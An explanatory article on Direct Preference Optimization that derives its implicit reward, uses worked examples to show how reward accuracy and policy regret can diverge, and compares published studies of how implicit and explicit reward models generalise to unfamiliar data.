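# Whether DPO's learned policy is optimal when its implicit reward generalises poorly

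## What is DPO's implicit reward, and why would its accuracy matter for the policy?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. DPO drops the scoring model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. The change in a response's probability from before training to after can still serve as a score, called the implicit reward. Researchers can test how well this score separates good responses from bad ones. If it does so poorly, the language model may be poor too, because the score is computed from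 its probabilities. Whether that follows depends on the mathematical relationship between the two.

### Preference pairs and the reward behind them

DPO trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt $x$, a response $y_w$ that a rater preferred, and a response $y_l$ that the rater rejected. In the standard setup, a language model that has had some supervised fine-tuning writes both responses, and a person or another language model picks the better one.

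The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It assumes that every response has a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

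Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) gives the higher-reward response an 80% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference in rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

Nobody observes $r^*$, so RLHF estimates it with an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs.

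The second stage of RLHF concerns the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so as to maximise the KL-regularised objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, and the second is a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training starts. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses that the policy generates. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers. In the DPO literature, an optimal policy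 usually means one that maximises this objective with the true reward $r^*$.

According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), optimising the objective by reinforcement learning requires holding four models in memory at once, while DPO requires two.

### From reward to policy and back

DPO rests on the fact that the objective has an exact solution. For a single prompt, define

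$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This distribution takes the reference model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. A little algebra then shows that the objective, for any policy $\pi$, equals

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

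The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The formula is of little direct use because computing $Z(x)$ requires summing over every possible response.

The next step is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

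The troublesome term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a formula for human preferences that mentions no reward at all, only $\pi^*$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, fit it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, and the result is the DPO loss:

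$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l)\big].$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the probability of the preferred response under $\pi_\theta$ divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected response. The formula is the loss of the explicit reward model with a different reward inserted, namely the implicit reward

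$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that explicit and implicit reward models are similar and can share training pairs, loss and initial language model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, whereas an implicit one computes it from the probabilities the network assigns to the response's tokens.

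Rafailov and colleagues prove that, if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, then for any reward function there is exactly one policy whose implicit reward matches it up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy, so the special form of the implicit reward does not limit which preferences or optimal policies it can represent.

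### One pair, worked through

Set $\beta = 1$ and take a single pair with invented probabilities.

| Response | Reference model | Trained policy | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.69 |
| Rejected | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.5 | −0.69 |

The implicit reward margin is 0.69 − (−0.69) = 1.39, which corresponds to a prediction that 80% of raters choose the preferred response. The loss on the pair is therefore −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Before training, both ratios were 1, so the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69.

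Whether training should stop here depends on the raters. Suppose that 80% of them do choose the first response. The other 20% of labels then favour the second response, with a loss of 1.61 each, and the average loss is 0.50, the lowest that any margin can give. The implicit margin equals the true one, so the policy's odds between these two responses are exactly right for the objective at this $\beta$. The policy still gives the rejected response twice the probability of the preferred one, down from eight times before training.

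In practice $\beta$ is smaller. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. At 0.1, the probabilities in the table would give a margin of only 0.14, and the odds would have to shift by a factor of $4^{10}$, roughly a million, to match an 80% preference. Modest changes at each token can produce a shift that large, because the probability of a whole response is a product over perhaps hundreds of tokens.

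### What the equivalence with RLHF assumes

The derivation shows that DPO and RLHF aim at the same policy. DPO training produces that policy only if several conditions hold.

People's preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry model. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward $r^*$ exists for either method to recover.

The data must cover the possible responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) assumes this by drawing both responses in each pair from the reference model, so that any response the model might produce can appear in a comparison. Projects often reuse public datasets whose responses came from some other model. As a partial remedy, Rafailov and colleagues recommended first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data.

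The policy class must be unrestricted, because the proof of the closed-form solution lets $\pi$ be any probability distribution. A neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some distributions.

Finally, training must fully minimise the loss on data that show each preference in its true proportion. This is hard to meet because, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out, most preference datasets record only one rater's verdict per pair or only the majority's. In the worked example, the best margin was finite because a fifth of the labels disagreed with the rest. With a single label, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin grows, so an unrestricted policy that fully minimised it would put infinite odds on a preference that only 80% of people share.

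Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF-optimal policy to give the preferred response the higher probability, which fails when the reference model favours the other response too strongly. The worked example violates this condition, yet the DPO loss, averaged over the 80/20 split, has its minimum exactly at the optimal odds. In their proof, they shift the optimal policy slightly further towards the preferred response and note that the loss falls. It does fall if every label on the pair favours the same response, but then it falls whether or not their condition holds. The divergence they describe therefore seems to result from one-sided labels rather than from a reference model that ranks the responses badly. It is still a practical concern, because most datasets have one-sided labels.

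Optimality here is also relative to the reference model and to $\beta$. Hu and colleagues instead measure policies against an ideal without the penalty. They prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that if a policy trained with any of a broad family of losses, including DPO's, moves closer to this ideal on prompts where the reference model was poor, it moves away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model already matched it. The problem lies in the objective, so it also applies to RLHF wherever the equivalence holds.

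### Three ways to keep score

Studies of DPO report three different quantities, and two of them are easy to confuse.

Reward accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which an implicit or explicit reward is higher for the preferred response. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so a reward that gave every response the same score would have 50% accuracy. How much higher one response scores than the other does not affect accuracy.

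Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy itself gives the preferred response the higher probability, regardless of the starting model's probabilities. The pair in the table is correct under reward accuracy but incorrect under ranking accuracy. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more relevant in practice because users receive text sampled from the policy, not from the ratio of two models, but they do not recommend it as a measure of quality. One reason for caution is that raters tend to prefer longer responses, which tend to have lower probability.

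Nor is a perfect ranking what the objective asks for. Chen and colleagues show that if a fraction $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The reference model's odds remain in the formula for DPO's optimal policy, so if the reference model favours the wrong response strongly enough, the policy will still favour it after perfect training. For four public chat models, the ranking accuracy of this optimal policy was calculated on a dataset with several raters per pair. Depending on the model, it was between 67% and 91% at the least favourable value of $\beta$ tried, and 93% to 99% at the median.

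The third quantity, win rate, is measured on responses the policy writes itself, not on stored pairs. It is the share of those responses that a judge prefers to a baseline's. Win rate comes closest to what a user cares about, but it depends on the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO summaries with those of a policy trained by reinforcement learning, human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when told to judge only which summary was better, and 54% when told to consider concision too.

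### The claim in question

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) found that implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit rewards on unfamiliar data, by 3 points on average. The abstract motivates the comparison by stating that the implicit reward's effectiveness "directly implies the optimality of the learned policy", but the paper does not derive this claim.

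A reader could take two claims from this result: that an accurate implicit reward guarantees an optimal policy, and that an inaccurate one means a suboptimal policy. The second claim is what makes the accuracy gap a concern. Xiao and colleagues seem to read the result that way. In their survey, they rate DPO's generalisation to unfamiliar data as weak and RLHF's as strong, and for the weak rating they cite Lin and colleagues, who mostly measured reward accuracy. But the two claims are logically separate. Even if an accurate reward did guarantee an optimal policy, a good policy might still accompany an inaccurate reward.

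One version of the first claim follows from algebra. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward gives $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\hat r_\theta / \beta)$, so if the implicit reward equals the true reward $r^*$ up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the policy is $\pi^*$. But Lin and colleagues measured effectiveness as reward accuracy, which is the share of sampled pairs whose two responses the reward ranks correctly. Equality with $r^*$ also requires the correct differences between rewards, for every response the policy might give.

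The same algebra gives the second claim some support. An optimal policy's implicit reward is the true reward $r^*$, so a policy whose implicit reward ranks pairs less accurately than $r^*$ is not exactly optimal. This does not establish how far from optimal the policy is. Also, the accuracy gap is measured against an explicit reward model, which only estimates $r^*$ and still has to be turned into a policy.

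Early evidence hinted that a DPO policy could generalise relatively well even where the implicit reward generalises relatively poorly. Rafailov and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for the policy trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues later tested reward models on the same shift from Reddit posts to news, and found the implicit reward less accurate than an explicitly trained reward model. The two experiments used different language models, so their results do not contradict each other, and Rafailov and colleagues called for more comprehensive study of how DPO policies generalise.

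## Which errors in the implicit reward make the policy worse?

Lin and colleagues link the "effectiveness" of an implicit reward to the "optimality" of its policy. Both words have several meanings, and the claim can be true, false or empty depending on which the reader assumes.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, because the identity $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\hat r_\theta/\beta)$ is the closed-form solution with $\hat r_\theta$ in place of $r^*$. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove this as a lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The only condition is that the policy never produces a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

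The proof doesn't depend on how the policy was trained. The reference model has an implicit reward of zero for every response, and it is the best policy for that reward because any departure would only incur the penalty. A model trained to insult its users would be just as optimal for its own implicit reward, so this kind of optimality is not evidence of quality. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi et al., 2026) uses the same identity for models that learn to write code from test results, without human preferences.

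A stricter standard is the true reward, $r^*$. The optimal policy is then $\pi^*$, and a policy's regret is how far it falls short of $\pi^*$ on the KL-regularised objective computed with $r^*$.

One can also compare the policy only with those in $\Pi$, the set of policies that the model can produce with some setting of its parameters. Let $V_r(\pi)$ be the objective computed with reward $r$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest value of $V_{r^*}$ within $\Pi$ as its benchmark. This standard agrees with the previous one if $\Pi$ contains $\pi^*$. Otherwise, even the best policy in $\Pi$ has some regret relative to $\pi^*$, and DPO may fail to find that policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-response example in which training reverses a preference and lowers the expected reward.

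These meanings are easy to run together. Shi and colleagues summarise the two training methods in one line:

$$\pi_{\text{RLHF}} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\; V_{r_{\text{RLHF}}}(\pi), \qquad \pi_{\text{DPO}} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\arg\max}\; V_{\hat r_{\text{DPO}}}(\pi).$$

For RLHF the equation is a real requirement, because reinforcement learning has to find the policy that maximises the learned reward. For DPO it is just the identity above, and it holds for any policy in $\Pi$, well trained or not. Shi and colleagues conclude from the two equations that the performance gap between the methods reflects a gap in reward quality: "Better reward learning yields higher expected value." Whether that is right depends on how one measures reward quality.

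### From reward error to regret

Regret has an exact expression in terms of the errors in the implicit reward. The derivation uses only standard identities and does not follow any one paper. Fix a prompt, drop it from the notation, and let

$$\Delta(y) = r^*(y) - \hat r_\theta(y)$$

be the error, which is positive where the implicit reward is too low. Since the objective equals $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, the regret of the trained policy is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$.

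The definition of the implicit reward gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\exp(-\hat r_\theta(y)/\beta)$. Substituting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ yields

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\exp(\Delta(y)/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}[\exp(\Delta/\beta)]},$$

where the expectation is over responses that the trained policy writes. In other words, the optimal policy is the trained policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to the error. Taking logarithms and averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

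$$\text{regret} = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\Delta/\beta)\big] - \mathbb{E}[\Delta].$$

With many prompts, the regret is the average of this quantity over them.

If the error is the same for every response, the two terms are equal and the regret is zero. Only differences in error between responses to the same prompt matter. When $\Delta/\beta$ is small, the formula simplifies to

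$$\text{regret} \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)}{2\beta},$$

and this is exact if $\Delta$ has a normal distribution. "Small" is a demanding condition here. Up to a constant, $\Delta/\beta$ is the policy's error in the log-probability of the whole response, where slight errors at each token add up, so the exact formula is safer for long text.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) prove a closely related lemma in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. The regret in their lemma is $1/\beta$ times the variance of the reward error under a policy partway between the learned one and the optimal one. They write this as an equality, but the regret is half that value when the errors are normally distributed, so the result is better read as an upper bound.

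Either way, regret is quadratic in small errors, so halving every error cuts regret to about a quarter. This affects how much data learning requires. Earlier analyses bounded regret in proportion to the error itself, which implied that reducing regret to $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues reduce this to the order of $1/\epsilon$ for small $\epsilon$, provided the reference model's responses are varied enough. Their theorem also assumes that rewards stay within known limits, and they note that this assumption does not carry over to DPO.

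The regret from an error depends on how often the policy generates the affected response. Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose the implicit reward is 0.5 too low for one response and correct for all others. If the policy generates that response 30% of the time, the regret is 0.028. If the policy generates it 0.1% of the time, the regret is 0.00015.

When errors are large, their direction also matters. For a response that the policy writes 1% of the time, an implicit reward that is 5 too high leaves the policy's objective 0.04 below the optimum, while one that is 5 too low leaves it 0.86 below. In the second case, the optimal policy would write the response 60% of the time. Rare responses can therefore matter a lot if they are much better than their implicit reward indicates. Responses whose implicit reward is far too high seldom stay rare, because the policy has raised their probability far too much.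 The exception is a response that the reference model made extremely unlikely to begin with.

### Accuracy and regret can come apart

The formula depends on how large the errors are on the policy's own responses, while reward accuracy depends on how the implicit reward ranks the responses in stored pairs. Three invented examples, all with $\beta = 1$ and a single prompt, show how far the two measures can diverge.

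| Example | Reference model | True rewards | Trained policy | Reward accuracy | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded response | 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 1, 0, −5 | 0.073, 0.027, 0.90 | 100% on the one recorded pair | 6.7 |
| Reversed near-ties | equal | 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.330, 0.333, 0.337 | 0% | 0.0001 |
| Wrong scale | equal | 5, 0 | 0.51, 0.49 | 100% | 1.75 |

In the first example, raters compared only the first two responses. The policy's odds between them are about 2.7 to 1 (the table's probabilities are rounded), so the implicit margin is 1, the same as the true gap. The DPO loss on this pair is therefore at its minimum. But the loss does not involve the third response, whose probability can be anything as long as the other two keep their ratio. This policy gives the third response a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.0004 under the optimal policy. The response's implicit reward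 is $\log 9$, or 2.2, but its true reward is −5.

The untrained reference model has a regret of only 0.57, so a policy can fit the recorded preferences perfectly and still be much worse than the model was before training. Whether DPO training pushes probability in such directions depends on coverage, the extent to which the preference data include the responses a policy might produce.

Separate reward models have the same weakness, which Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. A reward can have a low error on the data and still lead to a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation shifts the policy away from the data. They also prove that a sufficiently low expected error on test data guarantees low regret in the worst case, but the error may have to be very low. Suppose that the first example's third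 response made up one in ten thousand of the test responses. Its implicit reward is off by about 10 relative to the other two, so the mean squared error over the test data would be about 0.01, but the regret would still be 6.7.

In the second example, the reverse case, the implicit reward ranks every pair wrongly, but the responses are so close in quality that raters would choose the best over the worst only 50.5% of the time. Each of the policy's probabilities is within 0.01 of the optimal one. Training made this policy slightly worse than the reference model, whose regret is 0.00003, but both have negligible regret.

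Some ranking mistakes do more harm than this. If the implicit reward reverses a pair, its margin is wrong by at least the true gap $g$. If those are the only two responses and the reference model gives them equal probability, the regret is at least $\log\cosh(g/2)$. This bound is 0.00005 for a gap of 0.02, 0.22 for a gap of 1.39 (where 80% of raters agree), and 1.81 for a gap of 5. All three mistakes lower accuracy by the same amount. The 3-point average deficit that Lin and colleagues measured could therefore add almost no regret or a good deal, depending on which pairs account for it.

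In the third example, the implicit reward puts the responses in the right order but is a hundred times too small. The policy writes the worse response 49% of the time, against 0.7% for the optimal policy. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes its accuracy but, as Lamparth and colleagues stress, it does change the optimal policy, just as dividing $\beta$ by that constant would. The policy in this example is the optimal one for $\beta = 100$, so a pure error of scale is equivalent to training with the wrong $\beta$. The problem would be visible in the DPO loss, which is 0.67 against a minimum of 0.04.

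Scale errors in the other direction arise naturally from one-sided labels, which let the loss keep falling as the margin grows. For example, the reference model might find two responses equally likely while 80% of raters prefer the first. If training continues until the policy always writes the first, its reward accuracy is 100%, compared with 50% for the reference model, which scores every pair as a tie. Yet both have a regret of 0.22. If fewer than 80% of raters shared the preference, the fully trained policy would have a higher regret than the reference model.

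### Does a better reward mean a better policy?

If a "better" reward means one that gives a lower value in the regret formula, Shi and colleagues' remark is true by definition. It also applies to RLHF, because a policy trained by reinforcement learning has an implicit reward too. If reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, that implicit reward equals the explicit reward model's score up to a constant for each prompt, and $\Delta$ is the explicit reward model's error. Otherwise, $\Delta$ also includes the error from imperfect optimisation.

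The policy can get worse even as the implicit reward becomes more accurate. In the first example, training raised accuracy on the recorded pair from 50% to 100% but increased the policy's regret more than tenfold.

Higher likelihood, which both methods aim for when they learn from preferences, does not guarantee a better policy either. The policy in the first example already gives the recorded preferences the highest possible likelihood. In one construction in Shi and colleagues' appendix, where the model cannot represent the optimal policy, the reward with the higher likelihood leads to a very slightly worse policy.

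Elsewhere in the appendix, they work out which loss a reward model would have to minimise in order to produce the best policy. They find that the gradient of the true objective matches that of a squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'}\Big[\big((r^*(y)-r^*(y'))-(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y'))\big)^2\Big],$$

up to a constant factor, where the current policy writes both responses and the gradient ignores the effect of the reward on which responses it writes. This agrees with the small-error formula, because the variance of $\Delta$ is half the mean squared difference between its values on two independent responses.

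Unlike this loss, maximum likelihood averages over the recorded pairs instead of the policy's own responses, and it compares predicted choice probabilities instead of rewards. The second difference matters because choice probabilities barely change once the reward gap is large. If the true gap between two responses is 5 and the implicit gap is 8, the predicted shares of raters who prefer the better response are 99.3% and 99.97%, and it would take hundreds of labels on that pair to tell them apart.

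The regret from this error depends on the reference model. If the reference model assigns the two responses equal probability, the regret is only 0.005, because a policy with either gap produces the better response nearly always. If it assigns the better response a probability of 1 in 1,000, the optimal policy produces that response 13% of the time and the trained policy 75%. The regret is then 1.0, because the trained policy departs further from the reference model than the extra reward justifies.

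A different choice of training pairs can bring the two losses closer. In online DPO, the model writes new responses for comparison as training proceeds. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampling scheme that also favours pairs with large implicit margins, which offsets the flattening of the choice probabilities. The gradient of the DPO loss then approximates that of the true objective, but the approximation worsens as rewards get larger or the implicit reward fits them less well. They tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), multiplying the true reward by 0.4, 1 and 4. As the scale rose, reinforcement learning on the true reward became clearly better than online DPO.

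The errors that matter are those on the policy's own responses, so each policy needs its own set of test responses. A shared benchmark cannot generally replace these sets, even if it scores responses with the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove a result of this kind for edits that remove a bias from a reward, such as a preference for long answers. They construct four cases that differ only in the reference model. The reward, edit, true reward and test data are the same, so any score computed from the test data is also the same. After optimisation, the edit raises the policy's average true reward in two cases and lowers it in the other two, because the feature it removes correlates positively with quality in some reference models' responses and negatively in others'. They extend the result to edits of DPO's implicit reward, for any score, such as reward accuracy, that does not change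 when the same constant is added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt.

The proof relies on test data from a source other than the reference model. If the reference model generated the test responses and $\beta$ is known, an evaluator can reweight them to estimate how the optimised policy would perform. Those estimates become unreliable when the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely generates, as in the first example.

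### What would guarantee a good policy?

A policy has zero regret exactly when, for any two responses the reference model could produce to the same prompt, the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in true reward.

If the implicit reward differences are close to the true ones, the policy's regret is small. Let $R$ be the largest absolute error in the implicit reward difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Shi and colleagues show that the regret is at most $R$. Applying Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, to the regret formula gives a second bound of $R^2/(8\beta)$, which is tighter when $R$ is below $8\beta$. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and every implicit reward difference is correct to within 0.2, the regret is at most 0.05.

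Shi and colleagues' limit for RLHF has one term for the error of the explicit reward model and another for any failure of the policy to match the reward it was trained on. The limit for DPO doesn't have the second term, because DPO computes its implicit reward from the policy itself.

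## How much worse does the implicit reward generalise than an explicit reward model, and why?

Most studies of the implicit reward measure reward accuracy, which is only a rough guide to regret. Their results depend heavily on the kind of unfamiliar data they test. In the two main controlled comparisons, the implicit reward ranged from 47 points less accurate than an explicit reward model to 22 points more accurate.

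### A gap of about three points

Lin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit rewards on the same preference pairs, starting from the same language models: Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. They used three training sets. HH-RLHF contains conversations with an AI assistant, judged by people. Chatbot Arena contains users' choices between two models' replies. UltraFeedback contains several models' responses to a wide range of prompts, judged by GPT-4. They then tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own training set and on pairs from five other datasets.

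The table gives reward accuracies for five of the nine combinations of model and training set, and the mean of all nine. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training set | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
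| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | Chatbot Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mean of all nine | | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

On familiar data, the two performed about equally, with the explicit reward model doing better in 52% of experiments. On unfamiliar data, it did better in over 90%, by 3 points on average and 7 at most. But both kinds of reward did worse on other datasets. Explicit reward models dropped about 10 points and implicit rewards about 13, so most of the loss is common to both.

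The other datasets differ from the training set in several ways at once. Two further tests with Gemma-2B separated a change of prompts from a change of responses. The first changed the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles, with the same raters judging both. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but two versions of Llama 3 8B wrote new responses and GPT-4 judged them. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

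In Lin and colleagues' results for Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit reward model in 4 of 15 comparisons. After training on Chatbot Arena, it led by about a point on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. After training on HH-RLHF, it led by 1.3 points on summaries and by less than 0.1 on WebGPT, a set of answers to questions from Reddit, but it trailed by about 5 points on Nectar and Chatbot Arena.

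Averaging these individual results gives smaller gaps than the summary figures: 0.8 points instead of 3.0 for Chatbot Arena, and 2.4 instead of 4.4 for HH-RLHF. Lin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the 3-point average is best taken as approximate.

They also scored the Gemma-2B rewards on *RewardBench* (2024), a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. The explicit reward model led by 6.9 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 5.7 after UltraFeedback. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward led by 3.8 points. Its biggest lead was on reasoning, where it scored 73.6% against the explicit model's 62.0%.

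### Paraphrases, maths and code

Razin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of distribution shift: token-level shifts, where the test responses are similar in meaning to the training responses but use different words, and domain shifts, where the subject changes. To compare the two shifts, they trained implicit and explicit rewards on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

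To test token-level shifts, the researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the responses in 200 held-out pairs, or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found one that changed the meaning. To test domain shifts, they used the maths and code pairs from *RewardBench*, and RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems.

| Test pairs | Implicit accuracy (%) | Explicit accuracy (%) |
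|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| The same, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| The same, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| The same, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| Benchmark maths | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Benchmark code | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The implicit reward averaged 6.3 points behind the explicit reward model on the three reworded sets, but 9.9 points ahead on the three maths and code sets. The pattern held when the researchers tried other learning rates and values of $\beta$ on the largest model. In this experiment, the implicit reward generalised badly to new wording but comparatively well to new subjects, so "generalises poorly" is too broad a description.

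A second experiment, with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH, produced the largest gap. Both kinds of reward reached about 97% accuracy on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On the benchmark's maths pairs, the explicit reward model scored 98.8% and the implicit reward 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Razin and colleagues class this as a token-level shift because the subject is still maths.

The classification does not fit these results perfectly. The implicit reward was worse at judging maths after training on maths than after training on general chat, when it scored 73.7% on the same benchmark. In training on maths, it may have learned wording peculiar to RewardMATH's correct solutions. Razin and colleagues do not claim to know why the implicit reward does better on some domain shifts, and they leave the question to future work.

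### Where the two studies disagree

The first disagreement is about familiar data, where Lin and colleagues found no overall difference and Razin and colleagues found the explicit reward model 10.6 points ahead. The choice of dataset explains part of this. On UltraFeedback alone, Lin and colleagues' explicit reward models led by 2.7 and 2.6 points with the two Gemma models, and were level with the implicit reward with Mistral. Those leads are still much smaller than the one Razin and colleagues found.

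Razin and colleagues suggest that even held-out pairs involve a mild token-level shift, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but not in wording. The same would be true in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but they trained on at least 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs instead of 2,000. A larger training set would leave fewer new wordings in the test set, which might explain why their gap was smaller. The studies also used different models and different numbers of passes over the data, so nobody has isolated the effect of training set size.

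A second disagreement concerns maths and code. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B rewards on UltraFeedback and tested them on the benchmark's reasoning section, which consists of those two subjects. The implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit reward 83.0%. Razin and colleagues took their maths and code pairs from the same section and found that the implicit reward did better on both.

The size of the training set may again explain the difference. On maths and code, the implicit reward was ahead of the explicit reward model after training on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and 11.6 points ahead after training on Chatbot Arena, which has 22,000 pairs. It was 5.4 points behind after training on HH-RLHF, which has 115,000 pairs, and 11.2 points behind after training on the full UltraFeedback set. Four results from different models and datasets can't establish a trend, but the implicit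 reward's advantage may well be confined to small training sets, so it isn't safe to assume that a model trained at ordinary scale would have it.

### Released models on public benchmarks

Benchmarks cover more models but with much weaker control. A released DPO model and a released explicit reward model usually differ in their training data as well as in how they compute the reward, so the reward computation may explain little of the difference in their scores.

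Early benchmark results favoured DPO. On *RewardBench*, recent DPO models did well except on the section made up of older preference datasets. On *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models notice subtle differences in content and ignore differences in style, DPO models were more accurate than comparable explicit reward models. Style also misled explicit reward models. One of the strongest at the time scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, when style favoured the worse answer.

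High scores on the original benchmark are also weak evidence of performance on harder material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor built from new human-written prompts, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, on average.

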